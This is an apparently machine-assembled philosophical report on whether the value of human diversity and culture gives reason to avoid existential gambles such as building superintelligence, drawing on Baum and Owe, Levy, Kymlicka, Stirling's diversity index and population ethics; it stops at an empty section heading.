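# Whether preserving human diversity and culture is a reason to limit existential risk-taking

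## What is at stake, and which gambles are meant?

Existential risk-taking means accepting some chance of human extinction, or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects, to gain some benefit. Philosophers usually weigh such risks by considering the people who would die and those who would never live. This report considers whether preserving the variety of human lives, relationships and cultures is a further reason to avoid these risks, and how strong a reason it is.

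Suppose a government or a company can take a step that nobody can undo. The step may kill everyone. It may instead give the people now alive far longer and better lives than any human has had, or create minds that are cleverer and happier than humans and that take humanity's leading place, whether or not some humans survive. The most debated step now is building superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence that far exceeds human abilities, though drastically redesigning human bodies and brains would raise much the same question. Those who would take the step cite the possible benefits, and those who would refuse usually cite the possible deaths. It is less clear how to count the loss of the languages, religions, friendships and family jokes that would end along with humanity.

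### Existential risk and extinction

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves describes an existential risk as a risk of an existential catastrophe, so the term's meaning depends on what counts as such a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition covers two kinds of event: the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) gives the same definition and distinguishes existential risk from human extinction. In simpler terms, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects for a good future.

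A world can suffer an existential catastrophe without extinction. If a few million people live on under a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow, humanity has survived but lost its good future. The reverse case, extinction without existential catastrophe, is harder. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a future with no human organisms but with billions of minds running on computers, all derived from scans of human beings. *Homo sapiens* is extinct in that future, but Earth-originating intelligent life survives, and if those minds flourish, their world is not a catastrophe under the wording of Bostrom's definition. The philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is just as broad if "humanity" includes the descendants of *Homo sapiens*, as it does on the reading in *Are existential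 risks just about humanity*. So a person could worry a great deal about existential risk without objecting to the end of every human culture, provided that something good came afterwards.

Mogensen thinks that what "humanity" should mean depends on why its survival matters. Someone who wants to conserve an existing thing of value will count descendants as human only if their bodies and minds resemble those of people alive today. Someone who cares mainly about the values that govern the future can accept even radically alien descendants, provided they became alien for good reasons. Mogensen adds that the definition matters less over shorter timescales, because in the near term the end of humanity and the end of *Homo sapiens* coincide on almost any reading. But superintelligence could make the definition matter sooner, if it arrives within a few decades and can do what its advocates hope.

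### Final, intrinsic and instrumental value

A thing has instrumental value when it is good as a means to something else, and final value when it is good for its own sake. Intrinsic value is final value that depends only on what the thing is in itself, not on its history or its relations to other things. Many philosophers use "intrinsic" for all final value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* lists "in itself" and "for its own sake" as alternative names for one idea. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, argue that a thing can have final value without having intrinsic value.

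One example in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) is Napoleon's hat. It is made of felt and silk, and Baum and Owe observe that without its relation to Napoleon it is just another hat. About 25 of his hats remain, and one sold at auction for $1.4 million. A perfect copy would keep the rain off equally well and match the original stitch for stitch, so it would have the same usefulness and intrinsic value. But people prize the original because Napoleon wore it, and he never wore the copy.

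Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen consider the objection that an object like the hat may be valued only as an indirect way of getting close to a famous person. Their example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They reply that the wish for a connection with her may explain how people came to value the dress, but it does not follow that people value it as a tool for making that connection. They compare the dress to an untouched wilderness, which people would still value even if nobody could ever visit it. They also point out that people have reason to respond to such things in particular ways, by cherishing the dress or protecting the wilderness, which is different from producing as much value as possible.

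A language can have value in more than one of these ways, since it is useful for talking and may also matter for its own sake because of the generations who shaped it. Diversity needs separate treatment because it belongs to groups, not individuals. A group is more diverse when it contains more kinds, when its members are spread more evenly among those kinds, and when the kinds differ more from each other. In Baum and Owe's example, a single frog has no diversity, apart from the microorganisms in its gut, but a frog and a human together have some. They say diversity is intrinsic to a group in the way that height is intrinsic to a person.

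This matters when we consider whether one group could replace another. If only diversity is valuable, any equally diverse group would be just as good in that respect, wherever it came from. But if part of the value lies in a group's history, a replacement would lack that part because it would not have the same history.

### Expected value, and whose lives count

People usually compare uncertain prospects by their expected value: the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a woman with 40 years left to live is offered a treatment that has a 10 per cent chance of killing her at once and a 90 per cent chance of giving her 1,400 years. With the treatment she can expect 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 years, against 40 without it. On this measure the treatment is better until the chance of death passes about 97 per cent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*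 (Bostrom 2026) assumes these two lifespans for the average person, 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it.

Anyone who ranks prospects in this way is risk neutral. A person who is risk neutral about years of life is indifferent between 700 years for certain and an even chance of 1,400 years or immediate death. Many people would care very much which they got, and standard decision theory does not show that they are mistaken. Under standard decision theory, a rational agent maximises expected utility, but "utility" here measures strength of preference, as Mogensen explains, and strength of preference need not rise in proportion to years of life or moral value. He adds that when a prospect has infinitely many possible outcomes, natural extensions of the theory's axioms require utility to have an upper and a lower limit. Total welfare seems to have no such limits, so a rational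 agent could not be risk neutral about it at every scale. Mogensen acknowledges that many philosophers find limits on utility incredible. Still, the sum in the last paragraph is one way of evaluating a gamble, and a person can reject it without being confused.

The result also depends on whose lives are counted. On a person-affecting view, only what happens to people who exist now, or who will exist whatever anyone chooses, counts. On an impersonal view, the lives of people whose existence depends on the choice count too. If the woman's case stands for everybody now alive, the calculation is person-affecting, because it leaves out people who might be born later. Bostrom deliberately confines his 2026 paper to this perspective. Adding future generations can reverse the result. If an enormous number of good lives depends on humanity's survival, a small increase in the risk of extinction can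 be worse than decades of delay. Bostrom notes that in his earlier work, even very long delays could be best on an impersonal view if they lowered existential risk.

The impersonal view does not necessarily protect human culture, because the future lives it counts need not be human. Mogensen includes every being with moral status, and he mentions the idea that digital minds, which would be easy to copy and might have feelings that no biological creature has, could add extremely large amounts of good or bad. The person-affecting view also does little to protect culture. If people stopped having children and those now alive enjoyed very long and excellent lives, humanity would end when the last of them died, but it is hard to find anyone for whom this would be worse, apart from any distress the living felt at being the last.

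### Three gambles

A survival gamble risks everyone's death for a chance of much longer or better lives. Critics of AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery. The patient may die on the table, but the disease will kill him if he refuses the operation, and about 170,000 people already die every day. Bostrom is right that no option is safe for the individuals concerned, but his comparison leaves out that when a patient dies in surgery, his children, his colleagues and the other speakers of his language live on. Mogensen starts from a similar thought, that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, and that the key difference seems to be that others will survive them.

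Yet culture is only a secondary consideration in the survival gamble. Extinction destroys people and their cultures together, and anyone who cares about people's welfare can condemn it without considering culture. Losing every culture would make a terrible outcome worse, but whether that changes the decision depends on how close the decision already was and how much the extra loss matters.

A replacement choice is a choice between a future of humans and a future of successor minds, artificial or radically altered beings that would take over humanity's leading place. We could face this choice even if everything were certain to go to plan, so it need not be a gamble. Suppose that each of Mogensen's minds on computers has a better life than any human, that there are far more of them than there would have been humans, and that nobody died to make room for them. Concern for welfare then gives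 no reason to object, and on an impersonal view it may even favour the change. Successionists, who think it good or at least acceptable for such minds to replace humanity, would not see this as a tragedy. But human culture may have ended, or may persist only as an archive that nobody lives by. Anyone who objects to this future has to appeal to something besides welfare, and the value of human variety and history is an obvious candidate.

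The timing choice is whether to take an irreversible step now or later. Bostrom considers it after his simplest calculation because the real choice is seldom "now or never". The heart patient can wait for a more skilful surgeon but must live with the disease in the meantime. Similarly, delaying superintelligence might give researchers time to make it safer, while people die whom it could have saved. Waiting also has option value, the value of keeping a choice open while people can learn more. This matters for culture because a society that has waited too long can still take the step, though too late for those who have died, but it cannot undo a step that has ended it.

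Waiting also carries risks. Mogensen calls human survival "a kind of gamble" that could go well or very badly, and cites Ord's judgement that humanity cannot sustain the present level of risk for more than a few centuries. A long delay prolongs exposure to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which would also damage human culture.

A single project can pose all of these problems. A company that builds superintelligence may put everyone's life at risk, may open the way to successor minds if it succeeds, and has to choose when to build it. Arguments about one problem do not necessarily apply to the others. For example, proof that the machine could not kill anyone would settle the survival gamble but not the replacement choice.

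### The claims that the argument needs

People who appeal to diversity and culture against such gambles rely on three claims, which are easily confused. The first is that diversity is good in itself, so that a world with many ways of living is better, other things being equal, than a world with one, even if nobody is any happier for it. Baum and Owe accept something like this for many types of diversity, though they suspect that diversity's value is weak compared with other values.

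Valuing diversity is different from believing that existing cultures, and humanity itself, deserve preservation even when something better could replace them. G. A. Cohen's value conservatism is a general form of the second view. It holds that there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when a more valuable one could take its place. A person can hold either view without the other. Someone who cared only about variety could welcome successor minds, which might found thousands of civilisations that differed from one another far more than any human societies do. If humanity had already dwindled to a single village with one language and one way of life, there would be very little cultural diversity left to defend, but a value conservative would still want the village to continue.

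Finally, the argument depends on the claim that these reasons are strong enough to change the decision, since a genuine reason can still be outweighed. Someone who mourns every dead language might accept the loss of a few more in exchange for a cure for ageing. Two people who agree that variety is good and that human cultures deserve to go on may still disagree about the gamble. One may give those things a modest weight that a large enough gain in welfare would exceed, while the other doubts that the happiness of strangers could ever make up for their loss.

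## Is diversity good in itself?

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas thought an angel better than a stone, but he denied that two angels must therefore be better than an angel and a stone. *Thomas Affirms Difference*, an article in the religious magazine First Things, quotes his explanation that "two natures are better than one only". He thought that adding a new kind of thing makes the universe more perfect in a way that adding another individual of an existing kind does not. If he is right, greater variety can make up for a loss in the quality of a world's members. People who think cultural diversity is good in itself hold much the same view.

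Aquinas's reasons were partly theological. In another passage he argues that creatures resemble God more closely when they can do good to one another, which requires creatures of unequal rank. On this argument, variety is valuable for what it allows creatures to do. Someone who does not share his theology needs another reason to prefer the angel and the stone, and even those who accept it may not value variety for its own sake.

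### How to measure diversity

Andy Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, divides diversity into variety (the number of kinds), balance (how evenly they are represented) and disparity (how different they are), and thinks that diversity needs all three. Twenty beetle species make a less diverse community than a smaller number of insect, reptile and mammal species. Because balance also matters, an electricity system that gets 90 per cent of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources.

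Stirling combines the three in one formula:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ × pᵢ × pⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two kinds in the group, and dᵢⱼ is the difference between those kinds. Each pair of different kinds contributes the difference between them multiplied by their two shares, and D is the sum of these products, with each pair counted once.

Suppose a town has two language groups, and we score the difference between them as 1. If each group makes up half the town, D is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one group makes up 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, D is 1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the town is evenly split but the languages are closely related, with a difference of 0.5, D is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the town has three equally large groups, each differing from the others by 1, we add up the three pairs, and D is 3 × (1 × 1/3 × 1/3), or about 0.33.

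The general formula raises the difference between two kinds and the product of their shares to separate exponents, both set to 1 in the sums above. Setting the exponent on the difference to 0 removes the effect of how unlike the kinds are, and setting the exponent on the shares to 0 removes the effect of how evenly they are represented. If both exponents are 0, the formula only counts pairs. Stirling doubts that any single index could be definitive, because people disagree about how much weight each part deserves and which differences are important. This disagreement is large for cultures. If two villages speak the same language but have different religions, a linguist and a priest would disagree about how different they are.

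The formula uses shares, so the size of the group makes no difference. Ten people split evenly between two languages are as diverse as ten billion people split the same way. The history of the kinds makes no difference either. A group split evenly between two newly invented languages that differed by the same amount would also score 0.25.

Stirling's interest in diversity is mostly practical. He mentions that a mix of technologies can encourage innovation and protect a country against surprises, and he warns that diversifying usually means making room for options that seem worse. His formula measures how diverse a group is, but we need a different kind of argument to decide whether that diversity is good for its own sake.

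### The space capsule

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing is good in itself by imagining that it exists entirely alone. Baum and Owe apply his test to diversity. They suppose that the universe is about to crumble into nothing. As its last action, humanity can launch a capsule that will survive forever, and it must choose three objects to put inside.

Baum and Owe first consider a choice among cups, balls and shoes. They would send a cup, a ball and a shoe rather than three cups, even though nobody will ever see or use them. They also think each additional cup would add less value than the one before. But they recognise that these objects, as the last remains of human civilisation, might matter because of the people they once belonged to, as Napoleon's hat does.

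Baum and Owe therefore replace the household objects with a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit", things that have never existed before and can exist only inside the capsule. Nobody knows anything about these objects except that they differ from one another, and Baum and Owe would still send one of each. The last version addresses the possible objection that even a blargh has some connection with humanity if humanity chose it. In this version, a random process fills the capsule, and people can only hope for one result or another. Baum and Owe would still hope for one of each, and they conclude with confidence that diversity has intrinsic value in at least some cases.

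The changes remove human history and human choice from the example, but they allow another explanation for preferring one of each object. Someone who knows nothing about three kinds of object has good reason to spread the risk. Blarghs might be worthless or even dreadful, in which case three of them would be worse than one. A cautious person who didn't care about diversity at all would therefore choose one of each, and would hope for the same result from a random draw. To rule this out, we would have to know that the objects were equally good.

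Baum and Owe also consider a case that comes closer to this. Three people will live out their lives in the capsule, and each life will go equally well whoever the other two are. Baum and Owe would favour a more diverse group. This case is also closer to the question about culture, since human beings and their ways of life now vary. It is hard to imagine, though. In any real group of three, it would matter a great deal to each of them whether the others spoke her language or shared her sense of humour, and it is hard to be sure that we have put such effects out of our minds.

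Baum and Owe are less sure whether variety is better when the things that vary are bad. Suppose the capsule must contain three people in pain so excruciating that it would be better if their experiences did not exist. Baum and Owe tentatively prefer that all three suffer the same type of pain, perhaps because the existence of each type is bad, but they say their intuitions are less reliable here. If their answer is correct, variety is good only among things that are themselves good or at least harmless. A defender of cultural diversity should welcome this restriction, since few people would think that a world with slavery became better, even in one respect, because its slave owners followed several different traditions.

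### The box that maximises diversity

Even if a little diversity is good, a great deal of it might not be. Baum and Owe imagine a box that can stretch to hold anything, from the Amazon rainforest to the whole human population, and that makes its contents as diverse as possible without changing anything else about them. Using the box takes no effort, and the extra diversity does not help or harm anything else. Should we put things into the box?

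Baum and Owe feel pulled in two directions. One intuition is that "more is better": if diversity is good in itself, more of it should be better, at least when nothing else is lost. The other is that diversity has a "happy medium", as in a painting, which can be too plain or too messy. The philosopher Katie McShane has described a world with so many kinds of living thing, so unlike one another, that nature would have hardly any unity. Baum and Owe answer that too many species can stop an ecosystem from working, and that this harm may be why we recoil from McShane's world. The box rules out such harm by stipulation.

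They favour "more is better", though without certainty. Besides the point about harm, they suspect that the preference for a happy medium is more a matter of taste than of morality, and that it reflects the limits of human minds, which cannot take in a very complex system. They suggest that with better minds we might be more confident that more diversity is better. But if we cannot picture extreme diversity well enough to trust our dislike of it, we cannot trust our approval of it either. The case for "more is better" then rests on the general principle that more of a good thing is better, and anyone who believes in a happy medium denies that this principle applies to diversity.

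Baum and Owe illustrate the box with language. The box might give everyone a common language, so that society can still function, and a second language of their own. People could invent and learn an almost unlimited number of languages, so each person's second language could be unrelated to any other. Yet this world would be monotonous in one way, because every second language would have exactly one speaker. The box could instead produce families of related languages, or some languages with many speakers and others with few. Which of these worlds is the most diverse depends on the definition of diversity. Baum and Owe tentatively favor variety both in the members of a group and in its overall pattern. If they were choosing 100 objects, they would pick somewhere between 80 and 90 different kinds rather than 100, so that some kinds had several members and others only one.

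This example is a problem for anyone who hopes that the value of diversity will protect existing cultures. The box could replace Welsh and Navajo with billions of new private languages, and on most measures the world would be more diverse. Most people who worry about dying languages would be appalled. Some of their dismay would be about the loneliness of people who share no language, which the example excludes by assumption. But they would probably also object if the old languages were replaced by invented ones with a million speakers each. They would then be objecting to the loss of particular languages, and the value of diversity does not explain that objection.

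### Bank robbers, sickness and taste

Some critics deny that diversity has any value of its own. Patrick Shin argued this about racial diversity in 2009. As Baum and Owe report his argument, he finds it absurd to care whether violent bank robbers or their hostages are racially diverse, and he thinks the same about philanthropists who pay for disaster relief. Racial diversity does matter in some settings, such as education, and Shin infers that its value comes from the setting and is not intrinsic.

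Baum and Owe agree that a value which depends on the setting is not intrinsic, but they are not persuaded that the robbers' diversity is worthless. They quote the international lawyer Sienho Yee, who calls diversity beautiful, glorious and special, and ask why this should not be true of robbers as well. If three robbers had to be the last people in existence, and their lives would be the same either way, Baum and Owe would want them to be racially diverse. This reply rests on their own intuitions and gives a reader who shares Shin's no reason to change her mind. They could have added that a small value is easy to miss beside a large one. Nobody thinks about variety while a gunman is threatening hostages, but variety could still have some value there. A small value would also fit the low weight they give diversity when they imagine a genie that could rearrange the whole cosmos.

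Mathieu Bouville points out that women are underrepresented in prison, so locking up more women would make prisons more diverse. He concludes that diversity is not the only value and may not be an especially important one, and Baum and Owe accept this. Bouville and Sahotra Sarkar also make a more troubling argument, that a mostly healthy population would be more diverse if more people were sick, and a rich population would be more diverse if more people were poor. If diversity were good in itself, sickness and poverty would then seem to be good in at least one respect.

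Part of the reply is that wealth is useful, so it is hard to judge whether a mixture of rich and poor is good or bad in itself. Baum and Owe compare two wealthy families with a pair made up of one wealthy and one poor family, and suppose that all four families are equally happy. The mixed pair is then less obviously worse. It might even be better if it is good for people to find happiness in different ways, although differences in wealth would then be only a means to that variety.

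Baum and Owe also distinguish differences in amount from differences in type. People who value biodiversity want many species, but they do not usually care whether one forest has 2,000 animals and another 1,000. Wealth and poverty differ in amount, so a person can value the variety of species or cultures without valuing inequality. Baum and Owe admit that the line is sometimes blurred, since carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide are different substances because they contain different amounts of oxygen. Sickness also comes in types, so a world with malaria, cholera and leprosy has more kinds of illness than a world with malaria alone. To deny that this added variety is an improvement in any respect, Baum and Owe would have to rely on their tentative view about types of pain.

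Those who value diversity in itself can still reply that on Stirling's definition a more even balance means more diversity, so equal wealth is the more diverse arrangement. That is true if we treat each family as a kind and measure its share of the money. Two families with half the money each score 0.25, and a split of 90 to 10 scores 0.09. But we could also treat "rich" and "poor" as the kinds and count families. Then two rich families score 0, and one rich family with one poor family scores 0.25. The formula gives either answer depending on what we count, so it cannot answer the objection, and we have to decide which differences are worth having before we measure them.

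The decision is especially difficult for moral beliefs, which are a large part of what makes cultures different. Baum and Owe suggest that we might see moral disagreement as part of the tapestry of human society. But someone who is sure that her moral views are correct must think that more disagreement means more people are wrong. She can value her neighbours' cooking and music for their variety, but it would be odd for her to value their belief that daughters should not go to school just because it adds variety.

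George Sher objects more generally that claims about the intrinsic value of diversity express personal taste and have no place in a moral argument. Baum and Owe answer that the same objection would rule out every claim about intrinsic value, and much of moral philosophy with it. They are right that appealing to intuition is not a special weakness of their view. But Sher's objection still has some force against diversity in particular, because Baum and Owe also discount intuitions that seem to be about taste. They give less weight to the happy medium because it looks partly aesthetic, yet the words they borrow from Yee to explain why diversity is good, such as "beautiful", look at least as aesthetic. The same standard would give them reason to doubt the intuition that diversity is good in itself.

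### Whether a second of the same kind adds less

Perhaps we can explain Aquinas's preference without treating diversity as a separate good. An angel and a stone might be better than two angels because a second angel adds less than the first did. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, developed a similar idea for populations. He observed that many people think adding people to a small population is more valuable than adding them to a large one, even apart from any effect on those already there. According to Grill (2015), Hurka begins by noting that Leibniz, Kant and Aquinas all seem to have valued the preservation of animal species. So it is natural to apply his idea to kinds, such as species, and conclude that the last few tigers matter more than the same number would if there were millions.

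Philosophers call this a variable-value view, because the value of an extra life depends on how many lives there already are. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* describes a version that multiplies a function of population size by the level of welfare everyone would have if it were equally shared. The function flattens out as the population grows. The result behaves like total welfare when the population is small, so extra people add a lot, and like average welfare when it is large, so they add very little.

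The first member of any kind might, for illustration, be worth 1, and each further member half as much as the one before. One member each of two kinds would then be worth 1 + 1 = 2, while two members of a single kind would be worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and three would be worth 1.75. A single kind never exceeds 2 however many members it has, so one member each of three kinds, worth 3, is better than a billion members of one kind.

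Aquinas's case is harder because he thinks an angel is better than a stone. If the first angel is worth 10, the first stone is worth 1, and values halve as before, two angels are worth 15 and an angel with a stone is worth only 11. Adding the stone would be better than adding a second angel only if the stone were worth more than 5, half the value of the first angel. So even someone who thinks repetition reduces value can prefer two excellent things of the same kind to an excellent thing and a poor one. In a choice between human cultures and successor minds with much better lives, the declining value of repetition would not by itself guarantee that the best outcome included any humans.

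Declining value can also conflict with Stirling's measure. Suppose a world has one angel and one stone, and a second angel arrives. In the illustration, the second angel adds 0.5 if both kinds start at 1, but D falls from 0.25 to about 0.22 because the shares of angels and stones are now less even. If D alone mattered, every birth in a majority group would make the world slightly worse. Baum and Owe do not claim that diversity is the only value, so they can say that the good of a new life outweighs this loss, while on Hurka's approach there is no such loss.

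This view has its own serious difficulty when applied to people. If value halved each time, the eleventh human being would add less than a thousandth of what the first did, which nobody believes, so the decline must be much slower. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, ask how slow it must be, given realistic numbers of people. Suppose humanity's future is so long and good that a comfortable professor today is worse off than the average person across all of history. Adding another such professor slightly lowers that average. If the number of people hardly matters by then, her excellent life makes the world worse, which Spears and Stefánsson find very hard to believe.

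To avoid that result, extra people must still add substantial value even in an enormous population. But then a huge number of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller number of wonderful ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a general claim of this kind the Repugnant Conclusion, and avoiding it was a main attraction of variable value. In a later paper, *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) describe two leading versions of the view as "nearly totalist" once fitted to plausible facts, meaning that they come close to simply adding up everyone's welfare. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) reach a related result: if our choices leave enough lives unaffected, many theories that do not simply add up the value of lives imply the same choices as some theory that does.

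These results concern the number of people rather than the number of kinds of people, but the same problem arises if we count a person for less because there are already many like her. If the discount is steep, the billionth speaker of Mandarin hardly matters, which is monstrous. If it is gentle enough to avoid that conclusion, a world of similar people loses little value, and declining value gives only a weak reason to prefer a varied one. It seems better to count each person's welfare fully and treat variety as a further good that belongs to the group. The defender of diversity must then rely on intuitions like those about the capsule.

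### When one kind among many disappears

Others share those intuitions. Baum and Owe point out that every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity, which opens by affirming the intrinsic value of biological diversity. A treaty's preamble is poor evidence about what is valuable, but it does suggest that the belief is not eccentric. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, observes that many people think a species' usefulness to us is not the only reason to avoid causing its extinction.

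It is less clear that these people value diversity itself. Elliott Sober argued in 1986 that in a world with many species, losing a few would reduce diversity only a little, while some environmentalists mind a great deal about losing even one. Neil Levy makes the same argument about cultures, imagining a machine that painlessly turns the members of a minority culture into members of the majority. Stirling's formula supports the claim that losing one of many reduces diversity only a little. For 100 cultures of equal size, each differing from every other by 1, D is 0.495. If one disappears and the other 99 stay equal in size, D falls by about a hundredth of one per cent.

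The loss is larger when the culture is unusual. If the lost culture is ten times as different from the others as they are from each other, D falls by about 15 per cent. Diversity therefore gives us more reason to save a language with no living relatives than one of several similar dialects. It gives the dialect's speakers rather little reason to save it, though they may love it just as much. Baum and Owe reply to Sober and Levy that diversity need not be the only thing of value, and that people may also value the species or the culture itself. This is a fair defence of their claim, but it means that most of the grief over a single dying culture must be about something other than diversity.

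## What is lost when a culture disappears but its people live on?

In *The Intrinsic Value of Cultures* (2002), Neil Levy imagines an "assimilation machine" that painlessly turns members of a minority culture into members of the dominant one. Baum and Owe report the examples of Inuit or Aboriginal Australians becoming English-speaking Western liberals. Everyone goes through the machine willingly, and they may be better off afterwards because they gain the advantages of belonging to the dominant culture. But once the last member has gone through, the minority culture no longer exists. Levy observes that many people think this is bad even if every former member benefits, and Baum and Owe agree.

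Real cultures have seldom ended this way. Settlers took land, epidemics killed whole communities, and schools punished children for speaking their parents' language. We can condemn all of that for what it did to people. Levy's machine does none of it, so whatever loss remains cannot consist of suffering, coercion or poverty. Because the machine destroys only the culture, it also helps us think about extinction, where it is hard to separate our horror at the loss of cultures from our horror at the deaths.

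Some worries about this case concern the members of the culture rather than the culture itself. If people agree to be changed because the majority has all the good jobs, we may doubt that their choice was free. If a woman ends up with new values, a new mother tongue and no feeling for her dead grandparents, we may wonder whether she is still the same person. To set these worries aside, suppose that nobody was under any pressure, and that each person remembers her old life and is glad she left it. I think most people would still feel some regret about the loss of the culture.

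### Why diversity does not explain the loss

Levy agrees with Sober's argument that when there are many species, losing one reduces diversity too little to explain how much people mind. A defender of diversity might reply that small losses add up. If we ignore each extinction because it matters so little, we will end up ignoring thousands. Karkathar's *The Value of Biodiversity* summarises Sober's response, which is that we cannot tell from this slippery slope argument whether we are at the top of the slope or near the edge. Likewise, if the machine assimilated one people after another, the loss of diversity would give us a stronger reason to object each time, and a very strong one when only two cultures remained. But people who regret the loss of Inuit culture do not usually think it would matter much less if it came early in the series.

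Sober suggests comparing species with works of art. Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, explains the comparison and extends it to cultures. Paintings and species are unique, their rarity adds to their value, and we want to keep them in their proper setting. If a fire destroys one painting in a museum that owns ten thousand, the curator mourns that painting, not the slight fall in the collection's variety.

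### Valuing each culture for its own sake

On this view, each culture has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Levy calls this value "intrinsic", but "final" is more accurate because a culture's value may depend partly on its history. The Inuit way of life would matter partly because of the generations who developed it on the sea ice. A newly invented culture with equally good songs could not replace it, any more than a perfect copy could replace Napoleon's hat.

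A record of the culture would not replace it either. Suppose linguists and anthropologists write down every story, recipe and verb before anyone enters the machine. This would satisfy what Heyd calls the archival motive, the wish to keep a record of things simply because they existed. He points out that this motive accepts that the way of life has ended. Most people who regret the loss would be relieved to have the archive, but I think they would still feel that something had been lost. They seem to value the practice itself, which requires people to teach it, argue about it and get it wrong.

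Some philosophers doubt that anything can be good unless it is good for somebody. Heyd reports Brian Barry's view that a more culturally diverse world is not better in itself, because we must always ask for whom it is richer. Heyd thinks that diversity would have no value in a world without humans, though humans can still value it for its own sake. This objection is less damaging in Levy's case than it would be after extinction, because there are still people who can judge that something worth having has gone. But if Barry is right, we have to find someone who is worse off. By assumption, the former members are not, but perhaps the majority they joined is. Heyd explains Bhikhu Parekh's argument that no single culture can express every human value, and that seeing another culture up close makes people less dogmatic about their own. The majority would lose that outside view when the minority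 joined it.

The regret might also be a kind of guilt. Heyd thinks that policies to support threatened cultures usually come from guilt about past injustice rather than an abstract ideal of diversity. Levy's examples make this more likely, because governments treated both the Inuit and Aboriginal Australians appallingly. To test this explanation, suppose that the roughly 400,000 people of Iceland, who are rich and not oppressed, all decide to become ordinary Americans and are slightly happier for it. Nobody reads the sagas as the story of their own ancestors any more. This still seems a loss to me, though I am less certain than in Levy's examples, so guilt may explain part of the reaction to those.

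Heyd also asks why we should grieve for the next culture to disappear if we do not grieve for the many that have vanished without a trace, or for the 99.9 per cent of species that, by one estimate, have gone extinct. One answer is that we cannot save the Hittites, but we can still decide what to do about living cultures. Another is that a loss can be real and still be worth it. Modern English exists because Old English changed beyond recognition under the influence of Norse and French, and few people who speak it today would want to undo that. But these answers create a problem for anyone who cites culture as a reason against a gamble. If the final value of a culture were enormous, most of human history would be a series of catastrophes. More plausibly, the value is moderate and depends on what the culture is like, so a culture organised around slave raiding would be a smaller loss, if it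 were a loss at all.

### What people need from their culture

The political philosopher Will Kymlicka gives a different account in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), where he argues that people need a culture in order to make choices. A girl deciding whether to be a nurse, a nun or a fisherman's wife finds these options in the society around her, and she learns what each would mean from its language and customs. Kymlicka therefore calls culture a "context of choice". He also thinks that people's sense of who they are is tied to their own culture, so they cannot easily exchange it for another.

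This is a good explanation of why assimilation usually harms people. Actual assimilation often takes away the old options before the new ones are available, and leaves people at home in neither culture. But Levy's machine gives everyone a complete new culture at once, along with the ability to feel at home in it. If culture matters only because people need one, nothing has gone wrong.

The same difficulty arises over time. Heyd gives the example of Jews who moved to America from eastern Europe. The first generation had an interest in Yiddish newspapers, but it is not clear that their children did. If the newspapers had closed before the children were old enough to read them, the children would have grown up reading English and not missed the Yiddish papers, which is more or less what happened. Kymlicka's argument therefore supports protecting people's existing cultures, but gives much less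 reason to pass those cultures on. Someone planning to replace humanity with successor minds could satisfy the argument by letting everyone now alive keep their culture until they died.

Jeremy Waldron denies that people need a culture of their own, even in Kymlicka's sense. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), he accepts that our choices need a background of shared meanings but sees no reason why these should all come from one culture. A person may take her religion from one continent, her favourite novels from another and her politics from a third, and live well. Kymlicka replied that such a person has not left her culture. In his view, an American who eats Chinese food and reads German fairy tales to his children is enjoying what American society already offers him in English.

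Kymlicka's reply seems right about that American, but it makes his argument less useful for defending cultural variety. If one large culture can absorb food, stories and ideas from everywhere and still give people plenty of good options, then a world with only that culture would meet the need he describes, because everyone would belong to it.

### Culture as a store of knowledge

Many defenders of threatened cultures appeal to the knowledge those cultures contain. An article in Scientific American describes the world's cultures as a repertoire for dealing with the challenges our species will face over the coming millennia. UNESCO's 2001 declaration on cultural diversity, quoted by Heyd, similarly calls diversity "as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature". Fishermen may know where a fish spawns, or healers may know which bark brings down a fever, when no scientist does. A society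 organised in an unfamiliar way may also show others that such an arrangement can work.

Nobody can say in advance which pieces of this knowledge will turn out to matter. Sober objects to the equivalent argument for saving species. He argues that our ignorance of what use a species might have gives us no reason to think it is worth saving: "Out of nothing, nothing comes". People board aeroplanes despite a small chance of a crash, so the mere possibility of disaster does not settle what to do. Attfield (2011), in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*, answers that the argument rests on probability rather than ignorance. If some of the plants that people have studied turned out to be useful, that is evidence that some unstudied plants will be too.

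Attfield's answer works at least as well for cultures. People have already learned a good deal from one another's medicine, farming and law, and can reasonably expect to learn more. But this value is instrumental, and a good enough record would preserve much of it. Skills are harder to write down than facts, which is a reason to keep some practitioners. The argument may be much weaker, though, in the futures that advocates of superintelligence hope for. A machine that could work out the chemistry of every plant would not need the healer's advice, so any reason for her culture to continue would have to be a different one.

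### How fast languages are disappearing

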